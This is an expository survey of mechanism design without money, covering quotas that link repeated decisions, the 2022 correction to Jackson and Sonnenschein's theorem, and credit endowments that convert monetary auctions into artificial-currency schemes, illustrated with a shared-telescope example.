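# Artificial currencies and budgets in repeated allocation without money

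## Allocating goods repeatedly without money: the problem and how solutions are judged

Artificial currencies are units that people can spend only within one allocation system. Organisations use them to share out a scarce good repeatedly among the same users when charging real money is illegal, unpopular or at odds with the organisation's purpose. Business schools give students points to bid for seats in crowded courses, and Feeding America, a US network of food banks, auctions truckloads of donated food for a currency of "shares", as Cai, Li and Wu describe in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026). *Near-efficient allocation using artificial currency in repeated settings* gives the further examples of shared computers in universities and companies, and vaccines for hospitals.

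In all these cases the organisation wants the good to go to whoever needs it most, but only the users know how much they need it, and a user who pays nothing for a claim has reason to overstate it. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, give the example of nonprofit work, where agencies often report their own demand and nobody can charge them for it. Mechanism design, the field that studies such problems, looks for rules under which people who have private information and pursue their own interests still produce a good collective result. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) credits Guo, Conitzer and Reeves (2009) with introducing the repeated problem without money. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints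 by Linking Decisions*, had already linked many separate decisions in a closely related problem, but their agents know all their preferences at the outset instead of learning them round by round.

### The model

A designer has one indivisible good to give out in each round, and the same agents want it every time. At the start of a round, each agent privately learns its value, meaning the utility it would get from the good in that round. Values are drawn independently across agents and rounds, so one value doesn't help predict another. The designer knows how likely each value is but not which values the agents have drawn. The agents send in reports, and the designer then awards the good.

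Over a fixed number of rounds T, an agent's utility is the sum of its values in the rounds it wins. If there is no last round, the sum is discounted, so each round counts δ times as much as the one before it. The discount factor δ is below 1 and is closer to 1 for more patient agents. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, use the version with no last round and multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ. This gives an average per round, which puts patient and impatient agents on the same scale.

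These assumptions exclude many cases, such as a user who needs three nights in a row or none at all, because the value of the second night would then depend on winning the first. But Jackson and Sonnenschein point out an advantage. When utilities add up and draws are independent, one decision doesn't affect the value of another, so any gain from treating the rounds together must come from getting agents to reveal how strongly they feel.

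The designer announces the rules and commits to them before the first round. The target is the first best, the allocation the designer would choose if all values were public. It gives the good each round to the agent with the highest value. The welfare loss is the gap per round between the total utility under the first best and the total utility the agents actually get.

### One round, with and without money

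Two research groups share a telescope. Each night, each group values using it at 1 or 4 with equal chance. At least one group has value 4 on three nights out of four, so the first best yields 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 per night on average.

Suppose there is only one night, and the designer gives it to the group with the higher report, tossing a coin if the reports are equal. If a group with value 1 expects its rival to be honest, it wins with probability 1/4 by reporting 1 and 3/4 by reporting 4. Lying raises its expected utility from 0.25 to 0.75 and carries no penalty. Reporting 4 is better whatever the rival does, so both groups always report 4, a coin toss always decides, and the telescope yields its average value of 2.5. The expected loss is 0.75 because the groups' values differ with probability 1/2, and the coin toss then picks the group with the lower value half the time, losing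 3 units of value.

No cleverer rule can do better than 2.5. Let P(1) and P(4) be a group's chances of winning when it reports 1 and when it reports 4, averaged over what the rival might report. A group with value 1 will be honest only if 1 × P(1) is at least 1 × P(4), and a group with value 4 only if 4 × P(4) is at least 4 × P(1). Together these conditions force P(1) = P(4), so an honest report cannot affect a group's chances. Balseiro and colleagues state the general result that, in a single round without payments, the designer can do no better than give the good to the agent with the highest expected value. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) add in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that a report in such a setting can at most reveal whether an agent's utility from the good is negative, zero or positive.

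The argument used three ideas that recur throughout the subject. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy, given its value and its beliefs about the others' values. "Always report 4" is an example. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting by everyone is such an equilibrium, which means that telling the truth is each agent's best choice on average when the others are truthful. In the repeated problem, Balseiro and colleagues require this in every round, whatever has happened before. By the revelation principle, a designer can in principle consider only truthful mechanisms without ruling out any achievable outcome, because if agents would play some complicated strategy under other rules, the designer can ask for their true values and play that strategy for them.

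Approximate incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement. An agent may gain by misreporting, but by no more than a stated small amount. In the single round above, a group with value 1 gains 0.5 by lying, which is too much to count as small. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* presents credit schemes for many rounds in which both the gain from lying and the loss in performance vanish over time. This weaker standard may be enough in practice, because few users will work out a complicated strategy to gain almost nothing. However, honest reporting is then not an exact equilibrium, so a welfare figure calculated for honest agents may not hold if some agents look for the gain.

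If the groups could pay, a second-price auction would solve the problem in one night. The group with the higher report wins and pays the amount the other group reported. A truthful group with value 4 gains 3 when its rival reports 1, because it gets the telescope for 1. When its rival also reports 4, it gains nothing, because it either loses or pays 4. Its expected gain is 1.5. If it reported 1 instead, it would win only half of the nights when its rival reports 1, and its expected gain would fall to 0.75. A truthful group with value 1 breaks even. If it reports 4, it sometimes wins against a rival that also reported 4 and pays 4 for something worth 1, for an expected loss of 0.75.

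A group's report determines whether it wins but not the price it would pay, and a group wants to win exactly when its value exceeds that price. Reporting truthfully is therefore best whatever the rival reports, which makes it a dominant strategy, a stronger property than Bayesian incentive compatibility. The telescope always goes to the group with the higher value, which restores the first best of 3.25. The groups pay 1.75 of this on average, but the designer receives the money and can use it, so none of the value is lost.

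### What repetition can do instead

Now suppose there is no money and the groups are competing for two nights. The group with the higher report gets the first night, with a coin toss for ties. The other group gets the second night, without either group reporting anything for it.

A group with value 1 on the first night gets 1 if it wins. If it loses, it gets the second night, which is worth 2.5 on average. It would therefore rather lose, and honestly reporting 1 gives it the best chance of losing. A group with value 4 would rather win, because 4 is more than 2.5. Both groups do best to tell the truth, again whatever the rival reports. The first night yields the first best of 3.25 and the second yields 2.5, so the average is 2.875 per night, which removes half of the welfare loss without using money.

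Opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by choosing one thing over another, replaces the price here. Making a claim today means giving up a claim tomorrow. The opportunity cost of 2.5 lies between the two possible values, as a price would have to, so it separates the groups that badly want tonight from those that do not.

The groups must care enough about the second night to wait. If they weight it by δ, waiting is worth 2.5δ, and a group with value 1 will wait only if δ is above 0.4. They must also trust the designer to keep the rules, because a group that expects them to change overnight will claim the telescope now. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) compares promises and denials of future service to money as an incentive. It notes that theories built on promised utility assume the designer can commit to such promises but don't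 specify how the designer would do so.

All of the remaining loss arises on the second night, when the groups have no later night to give up. Repeating the two-night scheme fifty times would not help, since every second night would still ignore the groups' values. To do better, the designer has to make claims count against an agent over many rounds. The designer can do this with quotas on how often each value may be reported, an endowment of credits to spend, or a running account of the future utility owed to each agent. Blanchard and Jaillet note that the folk theorem, a classical result on repeated games, already implies that such schemes can come arbitrarily close to the first best as agents grow more patient or the horizon grows longer. The theorem does not give the speed of convergence, which is the main concern for a designer with 50 rounds.

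A guarantee of a fixed percentage of first-best welfare can be a weak test of a scheme. Balseiro and colleagues report that the mechanism of Guo, Conitzer and Reeves achieves at least 75 percent once agents are patient enough. That guarantee covers many possible distributions of values, but in the telescope example a coin toss already achieves 77 percent. Later researchers have mostly studied how fast the loss shrinks as T grows or as δ approaches 1. Two other criteria are whether truthful reporting is exactly or only approximately optimal, and how well an agent does when its rivals do not play the equilibrium.

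### Credits, cash, queues and turns

In the two-night scheme, the claim on the second night is a primitive currency. Most real schemes use credits, which are easier to divide and carry forward. The auction in *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) is typical. Each agent starts with credits equal to its fair share of the resource times the number of rounds, bids from that balance, and pays its bid if it wins. With equal shares and 100 nights, each research group would start with 50 credits.

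The agents in that model care only about the total value of what they win and attach no value to the credits themselves, which is the main difference between credits and cash. A dollar that a bidder keeps can buy something elsewhere, so spending it is a loss even in the last auction, whereas a credit left over after the last round buys nothing. On the final night, a group will therefore spend whatever it has left even if its value for winning is only 1. Credits restrain an agent only while there are further rounds worth saving for. Agents also cannot add credits from outside, so a group with an unusually strong need all year cannot show it by spending more in total.

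Queues and paperwork, by contrast, impose a real burden in the present, so they can work in a single round, but nobody receives what the agents give up. In *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, Hartline and Roughgarden (2008) compare a lottery between two agents with a second-price auction whose payments are destroyed. The lottery leaves the agents better off whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower. With values 4 and 1, the auction does slightly better, 3 against 2.5. But when the two groups have equal values, the payment cancels the winner's entire gain. Averaged over all nights, the groups keep only 1.5 under the auction, compared with 2.5 under the lottery.

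A hurdle of the right size does better. Suppose any group that reports 4 must first spend time worth 0.5 to it filling in forms. Reporting 4 raises the chance of winning from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth 0.5 to a group with value 1, so the forms cancel its gain from lying. Each group has value 4 half the time, so the two groups together lose an average of 0.5 per night to the forms, which leaves 2.75. No scheme of destroyed payments can do better in this example, but the two-night scheme, which destroys nothing, does. Hurdles compare more favourably with a plain lottery when there are many agents. Hartline and Roughgarden prove that the shortfall from the first best can grow in proportion to the number of agents when there are no payments, but only with the logarithm of that number when the designer uses destroyed payments well. Their result is for a single allocation, so it is not evidence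 against credits spent over many rounds.

Simple rotation, in which the groups get the telescope on alternate nights, wastes no nights and asks for no reports that could be false, but it ignores how much each group values a particular night. Each group gets a night of average value every other night, so the total is 2.5, the same as for the coin toss. Balseiro and colleagues show that rules of this kind, in which each agent wins with a fixed probability regardless of values, can deliver any division of utility in which the agents' utilities, each measured as a fraction of that agent's average value, sum to at most one. For the telescope, such rules can divide 2.5 between the groups in any way but can never exceed that total. The two-night scheme also gives each group one night in two, and it improves on rotation only because the groups' reports decide the order.

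Taking turns can work very well when all the goods are available at once. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite McAfee's (1992) result that, under some symmetry assumptions, agents who take turns picking from a set of different objects approach full efficiency as the number of objects grows. In that setting an agent picks the object it likes best from those left, whereas under rotation it gets whichever good arrives on its turn.

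### Adding up the utilities of different agents

Every total above adds one group's utility to the other's, which needs justification. With money, the utilities at least have a common unit. A value of 4 means that the group would pay up to 4 dollars, so the total is in dollars, although a dollar may not mean the same to a poor group as to a rich one. Without money, a value of 4 is harder to interpret.

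Suppose we multiply the second group's values by ten, so that they are 10 or 40, and leave the first group's at 1 or 4. The second group still makes the same choices in the two-night scheme, because it now compares 10 or 40 with an average of 25, instead of 1 or 4 with 2.5. But the first best is now to give the telescope to the second group every night, since even 10 exceeds 4. The two-night scheme's score therefore drops from 88 percent of the first best to 63 percent, even though its allocations are the same. We can't determine which score is right from the groups' reports, because the reports are the same in both cases.

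Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we can add different people's utilities only if they are all in the same units, and that establishing this requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Many economists have held that such comparisons have no empirical meaning, and List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, gives Lionel Robbins and Kenneth Arrow as examples. Harsanyi thinks the sceptics exaggerate. Someone with a spare concert ticket does try to work out which friend would enjoy it most, and that judgement can be wrong without being meaningless. He concedes that we may be unable to compare very different cultural pursuits, and comparing two research programmes is perhaps closer to that case than comparing two hungry households. List takes a middle position. He argues that choices and other evidence do not settle the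 comparison, but that we can settle it without being arbitrary by fixing a link between utility and something observable, or by giving certain conditions a moral significance. A food-bank network that used need per client as the measure would be doing something like this.

One way to deal with this problem is to state openly how much weight each agent's value gets. Balseiro and colleagues show that every efficient division of utility results from giving the good to the agent with the highest weighted value, for some choice of weights. Weights of 1 and 0.1 would undo the rescaling in the telescope example, and any argument would then be about the weights, as it should be. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) allows "value" to mean the designer's own assessment of the social worth of serving an agent. Tokarski observes that research on allocation without money has largely preferred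 criteria that avoid comparing people, such as Pareto efficiency (no agent can gain without another losing), and argues that these fit poorly with social programmes, which aim to reach the applicants in greatest need.

Another way to judge a mechanism is to compare each agent's utility only with a benchmark for that same agent. In *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer use an agent's "ideal utility", roughly the most it could get from its fair share of the rounds, and ask what fraction of that it can secure. Rescaling an agent's values multiplies both utilities by the same factor, so the fraction doesn't change.

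Jackson and Sonnenschein likewise need no comparison between people, because their target can be any outcome that is Pareto efficient before the agents learn their preferences. They write that linking two decisions lets the designer ask each agent, "Which decision do you care more about?" An agent can answer by comparing its own values. Spending credits on one night rather than another shows which night an agent prefers, but not whether it needs the telescope more than its rival does. I would therefore trust credit spending as evidence of each agent's own priorities more than I would trust any total computed from it.

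## Rationing claims: quotas on how often each value may be reported

The simplest way to make a claim count against an agent is to limit how many claims it can make. Jackson and Sonnenschein name Townsend (1982) as one of their closest forerunners. He studied two parties who share risk repeatedly. One has a steady income and does not mind risk, while the other has an income that varies between high and low and wants compensation in the bad periods. If only the second party sees its own income, it can claim that every period is bad. Townsend noted that limiting the number of such claims brings them close to an efficient outcome.

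Jackson and Sonnenschein extended this limit from insurance to collective decisions in general, and applied it to every possible report. Their linking mechanism takes K independent copies of the same decision. In the basic version, each agent knows all K of its values at the start and reports one value for each copy. It must report each value as often as the designer expects that value to occur. If an agent has value 4 with probability 1/2, for example, it must report 4 on exactly half of the copies. The designer then treats the reports as true and applies the target rule to each copy separately.

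Suppose the two research groups that share a telescope learn in January how much they will value each of the next 100 nights. Each group must report 4 on 50 nights and 1 on the other 50. The group with the higher report gets the night, and a coin toss breaks ties. A group can lie about any one night, but it cannot exaggerate overall, because every false 4 uses up a 4 it could have reported on a night it cares about.

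### Voting and bargaining

Jackson and Sonnenschein's first example is a vote. Two agents must choose between options a and b. An agent's value is its utility from b minus its utility from a, and is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The sign shows which option the agent prefers and the size shows how strongly. The goal is to choose the option with the higher total utility, or to toss a coin if the values sum to zero.

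With a single decision, an agent with value 1 always does better by reporting 2, so the designer cannot learn how strongly anyone feels. The best rule that treats both agents and both options alike is an ordinary vote with a coin toss for ties. A quarter of the time, the agents disagree and one cares more than the other. The coin toss then picks the wrong option half the time, so one decision in eight is wrong.

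Linking just two decisions halves that error rate, as Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) show in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*. Each agent must report a strong preference on one decision and a weak preference on the other, but may choose the signs freely. An agent that feels more strongly about one decision reports truthfully, and an agent that feels equally strongly about both picks at random which to report as strong. Giving each agent three votes and requiring it to cast at least one on each decision has the same effect and resembles Casella's "storable votes".

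Linking the two decisions helps when, for example, one agent has values 2 and 1 on them and the other has −1 and −2. Separate votes are tied on both decisions, and the coin may give each agent its way on the decision it cares less about. Both agents would then prefer to swap outcomes, and the linked rule makes that swap. With more decisions, the designer can require each agent to report each of the four values on exactly a quarter of them, and the share of wrong decisions falls towards zero.

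The second example is a problem that money alone does not solve. A seller values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all with equal chance. The goal is for them to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at a price halfway between the two values. If both are honest, a buyer with value 1 always trades, pays 0.75 on average and gains 0.25 on average. If she reports 0.8 instead, she loses the trade with a seller whose value is 0.9, but she pays only 0.6 on average when she does trade, and her expected gain rises to 0.32. Jackson and Sonnenschein cite a theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) that no payments here can make honesty optimal, produce every worthwhile trade and leave both sides willing to take part, all at once.

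Now suppose the buyer and seller bargain over many objects, and each must report each of their five possible values for exactly a fifth of the objects. If the buyer understates her value for one object, she must overstate it for another. Say she values one object at 1 and another at 0.8. If she swaps the two reports, she expects to gain 0.32 on the first object and 0.05 on the second. The total is 0.37, less than the 0.41 she would expect from reporting truthfully.

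Bad luck can still make an agent regret taking part. A seller might value all 500 objects at 0.7 or more, but the quota would require her to report 0.1 for 100 of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each agent cancel all the trades once the reports are in. They do not let agents cancel trades one at a time, because an agent could then lie about some objects and back out of the trades that went badly.

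### The linking theorem

The theorem applies to any target that is ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning Pareto efficient in expected utility before the agents learn their values. Jackson and Sonnenschein call a strategy approximately truthful if it contains as few false reports as the quota allows. Their theorem has five parts:

1. For every K, the mechanism has a Bayes–Nash equilibrium in which all agents are approximately truthful.
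2. In these equilibria, the probability that the decision on any given copy differs from the target goes to zero as K grows.
3. An agent that is approximately truthful secures an expected utility per copy that approaches its utility under the target, whatever the other agents do.
4. In every equilibrium, including any that are not truthful, each agent's expected utility per copy approaches that same level.
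5. If some agents jointly deviate from an equilibrium, the most that any of them can gain per copy goes to zero.

The first of the proof's two steps uses the law of large numbers. Over many nights, a group's values will occur with frequencies close to their probabilities, so the quota will require few false reports relative to K. But this does not show that the group will be honest, since it could meet the quota exactly and still report its 4s on the wrong nights.

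The second step rules out such swaps. In the telescope example, a report of 4 still wins with probability 3/4 and a report of 1 with probability 1/4, because the rival must report 4 on half the nights and the group cannot predict which. For one night worth 4 and another worth 1, honest reports yield an expected total of 4 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 3.25, while swapped reports yield 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.75.

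For the general case, suppose that an agent could gain by swapping its reports between copies. The swap would leave the frequency of each report unchanged, so the other agents would expect the same utility as before. Building the swap into the target rule would then make one agent better off and nobody worse off, which is impossible because the target is ex ante Pareto efficient. The same argument covers reshuffles among any number of copies. It requires the other agents to treat the copies alike, and Jackson and Sonnenschein show that there is an equilibrium in which they do.

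The guarantee in the third part comes from the rival's quota. Even if the second research group wants only to hurt the first, it must report 4 on exactly half the nights, and it does not know which nights the first group values. An honest first group therefore still wins three quarters of the nights on which it reports 4, and a quarter of the rest. The fourth part then follows without a search for equilibria, because no agent will accept less than it can secure, and none can get more than its target utility unless another gets less.

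With three or more agents, rivals could meet their quotas and still coordinate. Two groups might report 4 on alternate nights so that a third group always faces at least one 4. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore have the designer check whether any agents' joint reports depart too far from the pattern that independent values would produce. If they do, the designer replaces those reports with random ones.

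### Targets that are not efficient

Suppose the designer instead wanted to give the telescope to the group that valued it less. Reporting 1 would win with probability 3/4, so each group would report 1 on the nights worth 4 and 4 on the nights worth 1, and would still meet its quota. The telescope would go to the group that valued it more, and adding more nights would not help.

Efficiency is sufficient to prevent this but not necessary. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, identify the exact condition, which is called cyclical monotonicity. Let U(r, v) be the expected utility of an agent with value v that reports r while the others are truthful. Let τ be any permutation of the possible values, so that the agent reports τ(v) when its value is v. The target is cyclically monotone if, for every agent and every τ,

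Σ U(v, v) ≥ Σ U(τ(v), v),

where both sums run over all the agent's possible values. In words, no systematic exchange of one value for another beats the truth. For the telescope, the only exchange is between 1 and 4, and the condition is the comparison of 3.25 with 1.75.

A designer can also use quotas to pursue its own goals, even when the agents would all prefer a different rule, as long as its target meets this condition. For example, the designer might want to close the telescope whenever both groups report 1, to save on running costs. This wastes nights that the groups could have used, but neither group gains from a swap, because a report of 4 still wins with probability 3/4 and a report of 1 now never wins.

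Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that if a target fails cyclical monotonicity, no way of linking decisions can implement it, even approximately and even with payments. They credit Rochet (1987) with showing that the same condition determines which targets can be implemented in a single decision with payments. So with enough independent decisions and a known distribution, quotas can achieve the same allocations as prices.

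### What the quota costs

The quota sometimes forces agents to lie. If a group values 54 of its 100 nights at 4, it must report 1 on four of them. With two equally likely values, the number of 4s has a standard deviation of √K/2. For large K, this number roughly follows a bell curve, so its average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. Agents must therefore make about 0.4√K false reports on average, which is 4 in 100 or 40 in 10,000. The number of lies grows with K, but their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, the rate that Jackson and Sonnenschein give for their mechanism in general.

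When a group must report 1 on a night worth 4, its chance of winning falls from 3/4 to 1/4, so it loses 2 in expected value. When it must report 4 on a night worth 1, its chance rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and it gains 0.5. Both cases are equally common, so a forced lie reduces the group's expected value by 0.75 on average. Across both groups, the telescope's welfare loss is about 0.6/√K per night.

| Nights linked | Forced false reports per group | Share of reports | Total utility per night |
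|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 2.875 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 12% | 3.07 |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 3.19 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 3.24 |

The first best is 3.25 and a coin toss yields 2.5. A quota over two nights does exactly as well as giving the second night to the loser of the first, but the quota keeps improving as the designer adds nights. At 100 nights, it has already closed 92 percent of the gap between the coin toss and the first best.

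The guarantee weakens as the number of possible values grows. For an agent with m possible values, Ball and Kattwinkel bound the expected share of wrong decisions by (m − 1)^1.5/(2√K), and they sum these bounds over the agents. By this bound, a doctor who may prescribe a drug to a fixed share of 100 patients will give the wrong treatment to at most five of them on average. With five possible values instead of two, the bound is eight times as large, and the designer would need 6,400 decisions for the same guarantee. The bound overstates the practical harm in cases like the bargaining example, because it gives the same weight to reporting 0.8 instead of 1 as to reporting 0.2 instead of 1.

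### The 2022 correction

The factor m − 1 reflects a mistake in the original theorem, published in *Econometrica* in 2007. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects it. The first part of the theorem stated that there is an equilibrium in which agents lie as rarely as the quota allows. The proof showed only that agents never reshuffle their true values among copies, which is a different property when an agent has more than two possible values.

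Their counterexample has one agent, three decisions and three equally likely types. Suppose a research group needs a large, medium or small telescope each night and must request each size once over three nights. It needs a large one on the first two nights and a medium one on the third. It could lie once, by requesting large, small, medium. But if a small telescope is useless for work that needs a large one, the group may prefer to lie twice and request large, medium, small. It then gets a telescope one size too small on the second and third nights, but can still use both.

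One forced lie can lead to others in this way. Ball and colleagues prove that the number of lies is at most m − 1 times the minimum the quota requires. If "approximately truthful" allows this many lies, all five parts of the theorem hold, because m is fixed and the share of lies still goes to zero. With two possible values the factor is 1, so the counts in the table remain correct.

### Faster convergence and small numbers of decisions

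A quota that matches the expected distribution is not always the best one. In *A note on linked bargaining*, Cohn (2010) gives a buyer and a seller who trade many identical objects a slightly richer set of possible reports and a budget that deliberately departs from the expected frequencies. The loss then shrinks exponentially in the number of objects, so halving it takes only a fixed number of extra objects, whereas at a 1/√K rate it takes four times as many. Ball and Kattwinkel's bound cannot be improved for decision problems in general, but bargaining is a special case in which the two sides can also pay each other, so the faster rate may not carry over to telescope nights.

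Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, studies what linking a fixed number of votes between two options can achieve if honesty must be optimal whatever the other agents report. Under this requirement, the designer does not need to know how likely each value is. Hortala-Vallve proves that such a mechanism can respond only to how an agent's values compare across decisions. It must treat an agent with values 2 and 2 the same as one with values 1 and 1, so it cannot reach ex ante efficiency with any finite number of decisions.

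Hortala-Vallve's second result is that a mechanism cannot take account of strength of preference at all if it must also choose any option that everyone prefers. In the two-decision vote, for example, suppose an agent has value 2 on the first decision and 1 on the second, and learns that its rival agrees with it on the first but not on the second. The agent gains nothing by reporting a strong preference on the first decision, so it will report one on the second instead. Hortala-Vallve describes a rule that removes this incentive and still responds to strength of preference, but it sometimes overrides unanimous wishes. If two agents both have values 1 and 1, it chooses their preferred option on each decision with a probability of only about 85 percent.

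These results are consistent with the linking theorem, which requires honesty to be optimal only on average over the rivals' possible values. But they show that a quota can fail among colleagues who know each other's priorities well. The telescope example avoids this problem because the two groups never want the same outcome. Reporting 4 instead of 1 raises a group's chance of winning by exactly one half whatever its rival reports, so information about its rival does not help it.

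### What the theorem assumes

The designer must know the distribution of values. If a group values 60 percent of nights at 4 but its quota lets it report 4 on only 50 percent, about 10 percent of its reports will be false however many nights the designer links. With a price instead of a quota, a group with more urgent nights would automatically buy more of them. Agents, however, need to know little about each other because, as Ball and Kattwinkel point out, each can rely on its rivals' reports meeting their quotas, whatever it believes about their true values.

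Values must also be independent across decisions, because otherwise the law of large numbers may not apply. In an extreme case, a group either has a project that makes every night of the season worth 4, or has no project and values every night at 1. Half of its reports will then be false in every season. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a related problem, where a principal sets limits on an agent's choices in several decisions. It finds that linking the decisions brings no gain if the principal knows nothing about how they are related and judges rules by their worst case. Designers who know how values persist over time have better options. Ball and Kattwinkel describe one, a mechanism by Escobar and Toikka (2013) that rejects any history of reports that honest agents would be unlikely to produce.

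Independence across agents also matters, because quotas can fail when agents can predict which rounds their rivals want. Ball and Kattwinkel show this with an example of the following form. Suppose an agent values three nights at 3, 4 and 5, and knows that its rival values them at 4, 5 and 3. Each agent must report each of the values 3, 4 and 5 once. If both report honestly, the agent wins only the third night, for a utility of 5. If it copies its rival's reports, every night is a tie, and its expected utility is half the total value of the three nights, or 6. Astronomers who all prefer moonless nights could predict one another's preferences in this way.

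The last assumption is private values, meaning that each agent's utility depends only on its own information. Jackson and Sonnenschein wrote that an approximately truthful equilibrium would survive without this assumption, but Ball and Kattwinkel give a counterexample. Two agents may build a shared facility, and the first agent knows what it is worth to both of them. Each agent's value is equally likely to be −2, 1 or 3, and the target is to build if the total is not negative. When the first agent's value is 1 and the second's is −2, the first agent wants to build but the target is not to. When the values are −2 and 3, the target is to build but the first agent does not want to. These two cases are equally likely, so the first agent can report each as the other, meet its quota and get the decision it prefers every time. This leaves the second agent worse off. With private values, the swap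 could not have hurt the second agent, and the proof relied on that.

### When agents learn their values one round at a time

A telescope committee would rarely know in January what every night of the season will be worth, but Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism also works when decisions are made one at a time. An agent starts with a fixed number of reports of each value, and once it has used up its 4s it can report only 1. They prove that every equilibrium gives each agent nearly its target utility if K is large enough and the agents are patient enough for that K. Discounting in effect limits how many decisions a designer can link, because agents won't save a report for a later round they hardly care about.

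With two equally likely values and no discounting, the delay in learning values causes no loss. A group does best to report truthfully until one kind of report runs out. If it has 54 nights worth 4 in a season of 100, it will report the first 50 of them correctly and the last four falsely, which is the same number of false reports as before. The false reports now all fall at the end of the season, after one kind of report has run out, which happens with about eight nights left on average.

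With three or more possible reports, an agent has a new reason to lie, because it may want to save a useful report for later. Ball and Kattwinkel give an example where an agent cares about the outcome only in some rounds. In the other rounds it reports whatever will be least useful to it later, so quotas miss the designer's target however patient the agent is. The example depends on the agent being indifferent in those rounds. When every systematic exchange of values would leave the agent strictly worse off, quotas approach the target as patience grows. But Ball and Kattwinkel find that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even with a fixed number of possible values.

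## Endowments of credits: converting a mechanism with money into one without

A quota fixes how often an agent may report each value, whereas an endowment of credits limits only the total cost of the agent's reports. A group with more urgent nights than usual can still report them if it spends less on other nights. The designer needs a price for every report, and mechanisms with money already supply these prices. In *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2021) convert any truthful one-round mechanism with money into a repeated mechanism with credits. The designer calculates what a truthful agent would expect to pay per round, gives each agent T times that amount in credits, and runs the mechanism in every round with credits in place of money.

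Suppose the two research groups now value each night between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the designer wants to run a second-price auction for 600 nights. The winner pays the other group's report. The lower of the two values averages 1/3, and each group wins half the time, so a truthful group expects to spend 1/6 of a credit per night. The designer therefore gives each group 100 credits, its expected spending over the season. The higher value averages 2/3, so the first best is worth 400 over the season, or 200 to each group.

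Actual spending depends on luck. The amount a truthful group pays on a single night has a variance of 1/18, so its total over 600 nights has a standard deviation of √(600/18), or about 5.8 credits. In roughly two seasons out of three, the group would spend between 94 and 106 credits.

### Why worthless credits can work like money

If credits have no value outside the auction, a group bidding in a single auction would bid as high as it could. When a limited endowment has to last for many auctions, credits become scarce, and each is worth what it can win in the remaining auctions.

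Let v be a group's value on a given night, let p be the price it would pay (its rival's report), and let x be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The group wants to maximise the sum of v·x over the season, while the sum of p·x may not exceed its endowment B. The standard method is to replace the limit with a charge of μ for every credit spent, and to choose μ so that the group spends exactly its endowment. The group then maximises

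Σ x(v − μp) + μB.

The group can now decide each night separately. It wants to win when v is greater than μp, or equivalently when the price p is below v/μ. In a second-price auction, a group wins exactly when its report exceeds the price, so the best report is v/μ. The number μ, called the multiplier, is the value the group would get from one more credit.

Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2024), in *To Spend or to Gain*, derive this rule, a bid of v/μ, for commuters who bid credits for an uncongested road. For bidders with a limited budget of real money, *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) gives the best bid as v/(1 + μ), with the extra 1 because a dollar keeps its value outside the auction. A bidder with plenty of money has a multiplier μ of 0 and bids its true value. A group with plenty of credits also has a multiplier of 0, but its bid v/μ has no upper limit. Credits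 produce truthful reports only if the multiplier is 1, so that one more credit is worth one unit of value.

The endowment determines the multiplier. A group that divides its values by μ expects to spend 100/μ² credits over the season if μ is above 1, and 300 − 200μ if μ is below 1, assuming its rival is truthful. It expects to spend exactly 100 credits only if μ is 1. An endowment based on the wrong distribution of values would therefore lead groups to shade or inflate their reports.

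The same reasoning limits what a group can gain by lying. Each night, reporting truthfully maximises v·x − p·x, so no other report can add more to the group's value than it adds to its spending. Over the season, a group that lies can therefore gain at most as much value as it spends in extra credits. It cannot spend more than its endowment, so its gain is at most the number of credits it would have left over if it were truthful. This holds as long as the group would not run out of credits when truthful and its reports don't affect what its rival does later.

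### When credits run out early or are left over

Suppose 60 nights remain and a group has 5 credits instead of the 10 it would need on average. If it keeps reporting truthfully, it will run out after about 30 nights, having won nights worth 10. If it switches to a multiplier of √2 and reports 71 percent of its value each night, its credits will last and it will win nights worth about 14. A group with 15 credits at the same point does better by raising its reports, dividing its values by 0.75. It then expects about 24 from the remaining nights, compared with 20 if it stays truthful and lets the extra credits expire.

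Truthful reporting is therefore only approximately optimal. It would be exactly optimal if every group's spending always matched its endowment, but a group that watches its balance can do slightly better by adjusting its reports. This advantage shrinks as the season gets longer, because chance variation in spending grows with √T while the endowment grows with T. Over 60,000 nights, the standard deviation of a group's spending would be 58 credits, compared with an endowment of 10,000.

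Running out of credits also lowers welfare. The rival then gets every remaining night without spending credits, and a night is worth 1/2 to it on average, whereas the higher of two values averages 2/3. A group that is one credit short misses about six nights, each of which lowers welfare by 1/6, so each missing credit lowers welfare by about one unit. A truthful group falls short by 2.3 credits on average (counting seasons in which it doesn't fall short as zero). For two groups, the total loss is a little over 1 percent of the first best.

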